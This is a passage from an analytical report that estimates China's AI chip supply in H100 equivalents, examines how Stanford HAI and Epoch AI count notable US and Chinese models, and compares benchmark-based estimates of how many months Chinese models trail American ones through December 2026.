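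The 2025 figures support the same conclusion. By IDC's count, a 44% fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, leaving about a million of the year's 2.2 million for the second half. But Nvidia sold $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which is fewer than 4,500 chips at Epoch AI's central price estimate of $11,400 each. Unless IDC changed its definitions between the two reports, most of the million must have been something other than newly sold H20s.

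There are several possibilities, which may all be partly true:

- IDC may count cheaper cards, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro line, that analysts of frontier AI usually ignore. Epoch AI's estimates, for example, cover only Nvidia's flagship AI chips.
- It may count a chip when a finished server reaches the customer. Nvidia records the sale when it delivers the chip to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. H20s that Nvidia sold before the April 2025 ban could then appear in IDC's figures months later.
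- Some of the chips may be H200s from the first batch that Beijing let in.
- Some may be restricted chips that reached China through intermediaries. IDC's silence about the B200 and B300 leaves this open.

Old stock can't be the whole explanation. Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, and its $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025 would be another 400,000. Even if all 1.4 million had reached customers in 2025, IDC's total for the year would still include some 800,000 other Nvidia cards. Many of those were probably cheaper cards, since most estimates of smuggling are far below 800,000 Blackwell or Hopper chips a year.

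### From chips to computing power

Nobody can reliably estimate the total computing power of IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips without knowing which products they were. The possible totals vary enough to change which company is ahead.

Huawei's total also depends on the chip model. The Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, but Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies 0.49 H100e for each chip in the newer Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI expects the site's sixth building to hold 76,000 of these chips, out of a reported capacity of 100,000, and to add 37,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites a claim that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, launched in early 2026, has nearly three times the performance of an H20, which would put it slightly below 0.45 H100e.

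| | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, if all were H20s | 678,000 | 0.15 | 102,000 |
| Huawei, if all were Ascend 950s | 572,000 | 0.49 | 280,000 |
| Huawei, if all were Ascend 910Cs | 572,000 | 0.76 | 435,000 |
| Nvidia, if all were H200s | 678,000 | 1 | 678,000 |

If Nvidia shipped only H20s, Huawei supplied 2.7 to 4.3 times as much compute as Nvidia. If Nvidia shipped only H200s, it supplied 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as Huawei. If Nvidia shipped both chips, the two companies would supply equal amounts of compute when H200s made up somewhere between 31% and 58% of Nvidia's shipments.

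A small share of Blackwell chips would also make a large difference. If a tenth of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, they alone would provide 170,000 H100e, more than all 678,000 chips would provide if they were all H20s.

Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as the leading source of computing power in China. Its figures leave out smuggled chips and Nvidia's cheaper cards, and they rely on advertised speeds. Huawei could therefore lead in legally sold flagship chips while Nvidia led in the total number of cards.

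This comparison uses advertised arithmetic speed, which favors Huawei. DeepSeek got 60% of an H100's performance from the 910C, and at that rate Huawei's 435,000 H100e would fall to about 343,000. Arithmetic speed also understates the H20's value for inference, though for training Nvidia is still well behind in the H20 case.

Nvidia's position in training still seems stronger than its share of shipments to China. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market while Nvidia remained dominant in training the best models. Developers can keep using Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years, and chips they rent abroad don't count as shipments to China.

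Ranking by revenue would give yet another order, because revenue can diverge widely from the number of units sold. IDC's server statistics for the second quarter of 2026, which are not specific to China, show that GPU shipments fell by 10.8% from a year earlier while the average price of a server with GPUs rose by 43.6%, to nearly $170,200. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), who report these figures, attribute the price increase mainly to memory prices and component shortages.

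Shortages also affect how to interpret market shares in China. In October 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, and that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. By early November, the orders had grown to six million cards worth $70 billion, and the buyers expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026).

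The six million cards ordered are three times the number of accelerators that all suppliers shipped in China in the first half of the year. Some of the orders are probably inflated, since buyers who expect to receive a small fraction of what they request have a reason to request more. But the orders show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware, and that production capacity now limits its sales of this card. Because of that limit, Nvidia's share of the market could fall again in the second half of 2026 even if no customer chooses Huawei for better chips.

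## Counting notable AI models in the United States and China

The most widely quoted comparison of American and Chinese AI models is the count of notable models that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes each spring in its AI Index, using Epoch AI's database. Its latest figures for 2025 are 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China. The United States has 63% of the two countries' total but about 88% of their combined compute, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of where chips are located.

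### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI lists a model in its database if reliable documentation of it exists, it learns from data, and someone has actually trained it. Epoch AI then marks the model as notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It cost more than $1 million to train, in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
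- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognized benchmark, or standard test.
- It has a similar level of historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff consider it as notable as models that meet the other conditions.

Very different kinds of model can qualify under these conditions. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, meets the performance condition, and so does a leading chatbot. Staff can also add a model that does an important task more cheaply than other models, even if it doesn't have the highest score.

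The cost condition is lenient, because a model can meet it with 1% of the training cost of the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, so a few million dollars is enough.

Epoch AI finds models through a weekly automated search and its staff's own reading. It usually adds major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) warns that Epoch AI's process may miss models from countries that get less coverage.

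### Which country gets the credit

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A model from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Illinois would count once for China and once for the United States. The authors' nationality and the location of the chips don't affect the count, so a model that Alibaba trained in Malaysia would count as Chinese.

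Double counting is fairly rare. The country figures for 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) add up to 107, but the world total is 102 models, so at least five of the country credits are duplicates.

Changes to the database are a bigger problem. Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years, so Stanford HAI's count depends on the day it copies the database. Stanford HAI has counted the 2025 models twice, using a copy from February 12, 2026, for *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter it first published in April, and a copy from April 22 for the updated report. Its website still showed the April 22 figures in November 2026.

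| Year of release | Date of the database copy | United States | China | US share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First published in 2024 | 61 | 15 | 80.3% |
| 2024 | March 17, 2025 | 40 | 15 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | February 12, 2026 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| 2025 | April 22, 2026 | 59 | 35 | 62.8% |

Each year's figures come from a different version of the database, and the versions differ a great deal. Comparing them makes the US share seem to fall by about 18 percentage points in two years. Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, cites the 2023 and 2024 ratios together as evidence that the gap between the two countries has narrowed.

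### How much the counts change

Stanford HAI prints the world total for every year since 2014 in each report, which makes the revisions visible:

| Year of release | March 2025 copy | February 2026 copy | April 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | 37 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| 2025 | | 95 | 102 |

Epoch AI's count of notable models released in 2024 rose from 61 to 98, or by 61%, in eleven months. In its 2025 report, Stanford HAI had suggested reasons for the fall from 105 releases in 2023 to 61 in 2024, including larger training runs and more complex technology. In later copies of Epoch AI's data, releases fell from 119 to 98, a drop of 18% instead of 42%. Most of the original drop came from models that Epoch AI had not yet listed.

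Epoch AI also removes models, or stops treating them as notable. The total for 2018 fell by more than a quarter, probably because Epoch AI raised the citation threshold. *Data on AI Models* listed a threshold of 1,000 citations in September 2025, and Epoch AI's documentation from June 2026 lists 5,000. An older model that counted as notable only because it had 2,000 citations would no longer qualify.

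Between the two counts for 2025, made ten weeks apart, the American and Chinese figures rose by a combined 14, but the world total rose by only seven. Unless all seven new models were joint American and Chinese work, Stanford HAI must have credited the two countries with some models that were already in the database in February.

### Did China's count double?

When the 2026 report came out, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) stated that China's count had "doubled from 15 the previous year" to 30. The 15 is from the March 2025 copy of the database and the 30 from the February 2026 copy. Epoch AI's total for 2024 grew by 37 models between those dates, so China's count doubled only if none of them were Chinese.

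That is very unlikely. If both countries' counts for 2024 grew by the same percentage, China's would have risen from 15 to about 24 and the US count from 40 to about 64. China's increase from 2024 to 2025 would then have been 25% using the February copy, or about 45% using the April copy.

Stanford HAI wrote in the first version of the 2026 chapter that releases had fallen in every major geographic area, which suggests an even smaller change. If so, China released at least 31 notable models in 2024 and the United States at least 51. The true numbers were probably not much higher, because the world total fell by only three, from 98 to 95. At 51 to 31, the US share in 2024 would have been 62%, almost the same as in 2025.

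The exact 2024 figures are hard to recover from the report because its line chart labels only the 2025 values. The report's statement that releases fell is also not entirely reliable, since Stanford HAI kept it in the updated version, in which the world total rises from 98 to 102. Comparing years within one copy of the database also favors the earlier year, because by February 2026 Epoch AI had had more than a year to find the models of 2024 but only six weeks to find the last models of 2025.

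The first counts of 15 and 30 don't reliably show a doubling, even though both were made within three months of the end of the year. The first count for 2024 missed more than a third of the models that Epoch AI now lists, so the two counts may not have found the same proportion of models, and the criteria have since changed.

Alibaba's figures suggest that at least part of China's increase is real. Stanford HAI credited the company with four models for 2024 in the text of its report and six in a chart, then 11 for 2025. Alibaba's total for 2014 to 2024 is 14 in both the March 2025 copy and the 2026 copies, so late additions don't seem to have affected it much.

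China's count therefore probably rose in 2025, but by less than half. Whether China also gained on the United States depends on how many of the late additions for 2024 were Chinese. If the additions were divided among countries in the same proportions as the first count, the US share fell from 73% to 63% in a year. If Stanford HAI's statement about falling releases was correct, the US share hardly changed.

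### Who made the notable models of 2025

Companies working without academic partners produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025. The April copy credits these American and Chinese organizations:

| United States | Models | China | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | Alibaba | 11 |
| Google | 14 | DeepSeek | 4 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Tsinghua University | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | ByteDance | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | Moonshot | 3 |
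| Nvidia | 3 | Z.ai | 3 |
| University of Illinois | 3 | MiniMax | 2 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 1 | Shanghai AI Lab | 2 |
| | | Ant Group | 1 |
| | | Baidu | 1 |
| | | CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute | 1 |

In the February copy, OpenAI had 19 models, Google 12, Meta three and Nvidia two, while Alibaba already had 11. Most of the remaining models of 2025 came from South Korea, which had eight in the April copy, including four from LG AI Research.

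OpenAI and Google together account for 34 models, which is 58% of the American total. Without OpenAI, the United States would lead China by only 39 to 35. But China's total also depends heavily on Alibaba. Without either company, the United States would lead 39 to 24, with 62% of the two countries' combined total, so the American lead in the count doesn't come from OpenAI alone.

Each company's count partly reflects how often it releases models. Anthropic had about a third as many notable models as OpenAI in 2025, yet in March 2026 it had the top-ranked model in the comparison that Stanford HAI uses. DeepSeek had four, although its R1 model changed American opinion about export controls more than any other Chinese release.

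### Counting only large models

Counting only models above a minimum training compute removes much of the judgment about what is notable. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of that much training at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The training run in the first section's example used 60 times this minimum.

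Epoch AI finds that developers in the United States made over half of all known large-scale models and developers in China made a quarter. The United States therefore has at least about two-thirds of the two countries' total, slightly more than its share of notable models in 2025. However, the large-scale figures are cumulative, and Epoch AI's data has no Chinese model above the threshold before 2021 and only three by early 2022. China's share has been growing, so it is probably above a quarter among recent models.

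A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP comes closer to identifying leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass it, in March 2023, and a training run of that size cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 worldwide by June 2025. *Data on AI Models* gives only the worldwide number, so this count doesn't yet show how the two countries compare.

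Counts by compute are limited because developers often don't disclose how much they used. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to have passed that threshold. It also checked two Chinese leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena. These checks can identify candidates, but an efficient developer could reach the same score with less compute.

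Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 38% of the 3,731 models in its database. For the least certain estimates, which it labels "speculative", the true figure could be up to 30 times higher or lower. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts and training dataset sizes for several of their largest models. Anyone can check the parameter counts of Chinese models with open weights, which makes the standard formula for estimating training compute easier to apply to them.

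Epoch AI also tracks frontier models, which it defines as those that ranked near the top in training compute when they were released. Some of its explanations set the cutoff at the top five models, and others at the top ten. The threshold rises as developers train larger models, unlike a fixed compute limit, which a growing number of ordinary models pass each year.

### Figures for 2026

Stanford HAI will not publish its count for 2026 until spring 2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule. Epoch AI's database grew from 3,545 models in mid-June 2026 to 3,731 in late November, and 1,128 of those were notable. These totals cover models from every year since 1950, and some of the additions are older models, so the growth doesn't measure how many notable models appeared in 2026.

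Our World in Data warns that its 2026 data on large-scale models, last updated in May, is incomplete. Like the first count for 2024, any national split for part of the year would depend on how quickly Epoch AI found each country's models, and the American share would be too high if Chinese models took longer to find.

### Quality, use and the effect of export controls

A model that barely qualifies as notable adds as much to a country's total as the best model in the world, so the count can't show how good each country's models are. Two estimates of the quality gap use other methods. Stanford HAI put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023.

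The count is also a poor measure of use, because a model with a million monthly users and one with hundreds of millions both count once. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, argues that a small lead in performance can produce a much larger lead in adoption, since people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one. China could therefore gain a large share of users with only a few notable models.

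Stanford HAI's count also mostly leaves out models derived from open models. Jin and colleagues' sample contained 189 official releases and 1,792 models that other developers had derived from them, more than nine per release. They assigned each derived model to the country of its original, so a Brazilian team's modification of Alibaba's Qwen counts as Chinese. That makes sense for measuring Chinese influence, but not for measuring who is doing the development work.

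Epoch AI can include an unreleased model only if there is some public documentation of it, so its count omits secret models. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use and publishes nothing about it, the count will understate what that company can do.

These gaps make the count poor evidence that export controls failed or succeeded. The United States still leads, although China's share of the two-country total rose from 20% for 2023 to 37% for 2025. Part of that rise comes from changes in the database, and nobody knows how many notable models China would have produced without the controls.

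The bar for notability is also too low for a chip shortage to affect the count much. The 758 or so H100s that a Chinese company can still rent at one foreign site without a license could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks at 40% utilization. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, such a run would cost a few million dollars, about the amount needed for a model to qualify as notable by cost. The controls could therefore keep China from training the largest models while barely changing its count of notable ones.

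## How far Chinese models trail American ones in capability

Most measurements from spring and summer 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. In the autumn, American developers pulled further ahead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers the newest models from both countries.

A lag in months usually means the time since American developers reached the level that Chinese developers have reached now. The Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. It is longer than the backward-looking gap if Chinese developers cover that distance more slowly than American developers did. To estimate either gap, analysts first have to combine many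 test results into a single scale of ability.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark two numbers. The first is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The second is its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

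score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected, so a model does not have to take every test. It scaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150.

By this measure, Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures use scores through December 2025.

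In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models from any country. The closed models include Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview as well as GPT-5.5, and the open ones include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as well as DeepSeek's models, so the figure doesn't measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

Epoch AI's scores suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, higher than Qwen 3.6 Max Preview. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The best American models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score between five and eight and a half months before its release.

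Epoch AI also describes the gap between open and closed models as 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag. Uncertainty in the scores may partly explain the discrepancy. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the date on which it "matched" an American model depends heavily on what counts as a match.

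### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, and CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. These are its results beside those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

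| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
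| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

CAISI also used item response theory, but it fitted the statistical model to individual questions and left out the slope. The chance that AI model i solves question j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. CAISI then rescaled ability so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 13 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

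To estimate the lag, CAISI fitted trend lines to each country's leading models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself reported that V4 was level with models only two months old.

The result depends heavily on the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so the only cybersecurity test and the only abstract reasoning test each make up a fifth of DeepSeek V4's score. PortBench makes up another tenth, so the three tests together account for half of the score.

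Two of the three benchmarks are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check them. CAISI built PortBench and had not yet published a full description of it. CAISI also belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, so it is not a disinterested judge of how far behind China is. However, it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. The private ARC-AGI-2 questions come from an independent foundation. The cybersecurity test, which has the largest gap in percentage points, uses challenges from a university's training platform, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% there from a subset of the tasks. The best support for CAISI's estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose scores for Kimi K2.6, released the same month, imply a similar lag.

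The cost comparison is weaker because it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI left out American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The two models have similar ability, so the comparison is fair for a customer choosing between them, but it doesn't show how much a customer would save by switching from an expensive American model.

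CAISI also disclosed that it had dropped PortBench from the cost comparison because its own method could not handle the scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 did badly on both benchmarks. CAISI does not always find against DeepSeek on cost, although its first evaluation found the company's models behind on both cost and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

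Five months earlier, in November 2025, CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8% on a broad knowledge test and slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, but 50.5% to GPT-5's 65.6% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Chinese models have come closest to American ones on questions with short answers and have lagged most on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses software tools.

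CAISI has tested too few Chinese models to track the lag closely. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

### The 2.7% gap on Arena

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

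That percentage has no useful meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings matter in the formula that links them to votes:

chance that voters prefer the higher model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Under Arena's rating formula, a model rated 39 points above another is expected to win about 56% of their matchups, leaving ties aside. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change this win rate, but it would shrink the percentage gap between the two ratings to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%.

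A 56% preference rate is a real but narrow lead. It measures which answers people prefer, mostly on their own requests, and both models can handle many of those. Two models can therefore score close together on Arena and still differ widely on a hard programming task.

Other percentage estimates of the gap can't be combined into a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3%, which it called the lowest on record. Stanford HAI's figure from seven months earlier was already lower, so the two must be based on different measures.

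### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later released its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. It came closer to the best American models than any Chinese model had in months.

On Arena, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, in which models build web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text category.

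Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines its results into an Intelligence Index from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 scored 57, which put it third (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its results were particularly strong in office work. It came first in a test of automating tasks across business software, with 53%, and second to Fable 5 in AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks. The AA-Briefcase questions are private, so Moonshot could not have trained the model on them. But Kimi K3's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6.

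scaling01 converted these results into months by finding the American models just above and just below Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one, 155.5, from the benchmarks then available. This put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

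| Source of the estimate | Chinese models | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | The best at each time since 2023 | To December 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The ECI estimate is the better guide to general ability. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test in its index by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the index at the time. The index is a good measure of usefulness in office work, which was Kimi K3's strength. But the ECI estimate rested on a handful of benchmarks, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2.

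Cybersecurity remained the clearest shortfall. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 on writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But in 41 tasks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures those models' capabilities rather than what they will do for the public. Kimi K3's overall estimate was less certain than the others because it relied on one benchmark.

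### From July to December 2026

Kimi K3's near tie had ended by December 8, when American companies held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, released on December 3, came 12th with 47 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max 15th and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 16th.

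| Date | Index version | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 4.1 | 60 (Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| Autumn 2026 | 4.3 | 53 (Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 9 |
| Late October 2026 | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| December 8, 2026 | 5 | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | 18 |

Artificial Analysis changed the tests between the first three rows, and the scores for version 4.3 are those of the best Chinese open-weight models. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. In July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50, according to Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3 scored 44, according to a copy of the company's announcement in The Code. Changes to the index had doubled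 the gap between the two models to six points. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Kimi K3, widened the gap by another three points.

The gap widened from 12 points to 18 within version 5, so the increase came entirely from new models. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. GLM-5.4 scored ten points higher than its predecessor, but most of the Chinese developers' gains brought weaker models up to the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

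Huxiu also finds that Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage among top models. GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a tier below the company's flagship, scores 57 and costs $1.01. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it needs many more tokens to reach an answer.

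### Why the measurements disagree

The share of private tests explains part of the difference. If questions are public, the answers can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can train the model on similar problems until its score improves more than its ability. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes a similar effect when Chinese developers distill American models, and compares it to schools that teach students to pass tests.

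*State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. It used the Artificial Analysis index, which in mid-2025 consisted of seven well-known benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material to 40% to make the index harder to game, and version 5 raised it to 60%.

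Gaming cannot be the full explanation, though, because Kimi K3 did well on AA-Briefcase. The kind of task also matters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, and four long agentic tests make up 55% of the total. Huxiu reports that when version 5 came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the test of independent scientific research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open-weight models scored below 10%. Artificial Analysis lists that test as not private, so a lack of leaked answers does not explain the gap. Long tasks may separate models more because small errors accumulate over many steps.

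A developer can also choose benchmarks that suit its model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 accepts these results as evidence that Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding, but not that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

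The date of a measurement can matter as much as its design, because developers improve their public models in jumps. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was GLM-5.2, at 51 points, nine behind Fable 5. The next day, Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to three points. A measurement taken just after a Chinese release will show a shorter lag than one taken just after an American release. The December figures follow a month of major American releases.

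None of these indexes fully accounts for models that developers have not released. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it in April. In June, the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about the same level. Public comparisons thus recorded that level about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff could use it. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 thinks the American delay is longer, partly because American companies do more safety testing, and guesses that the true lag could be a month longer than the measured one.

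### Whether the lag is growing

The gap was probably shrinking until July 2026. The AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of the leading open models were Chinese. The ECI estimate of Kimi K3's lag is also below Epoch AI's seven-month average, though a single strong release can produce a short lag without changing the trend. The trend line from scaling01, which smooths out such releases, still showed a lag of about six months.

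The gap in points has clearly grown since then, but the lag in months may not have, because the gap can widen while the lag stays the same if developers on both sides speed up. If the American score kept rising by seven points every six weeks, the 18-point gap would represent less than four months of progress. That pace came from an exceptional burst of releases, so the real lag is probably longer. ECI or CAISI scores for MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would allow a firmer estimate.

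In July, scaling01 projected from the ECI trend that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% range for the trend ran from late December 2026 to June 2027. The timing of the actual match would help show whether Chinese developers are catching up or falling behind.

The size of the lag is also evidence about how much compute matters. China has between a fourteenth and a seventh as much compute as the United States. At the growth rates used earlier, a developer with that fraction of the leader's compute and the same methods would be 9 to 13 months behind. The measured lag in spring and summer 2026 was shorter, which gives some support to critics who think Chinese developers have learned to get more out of less compute. But national totals are a crude guide to what one developer can use, and rented or smuggled chips and distillation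 could also explain the difference.

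## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

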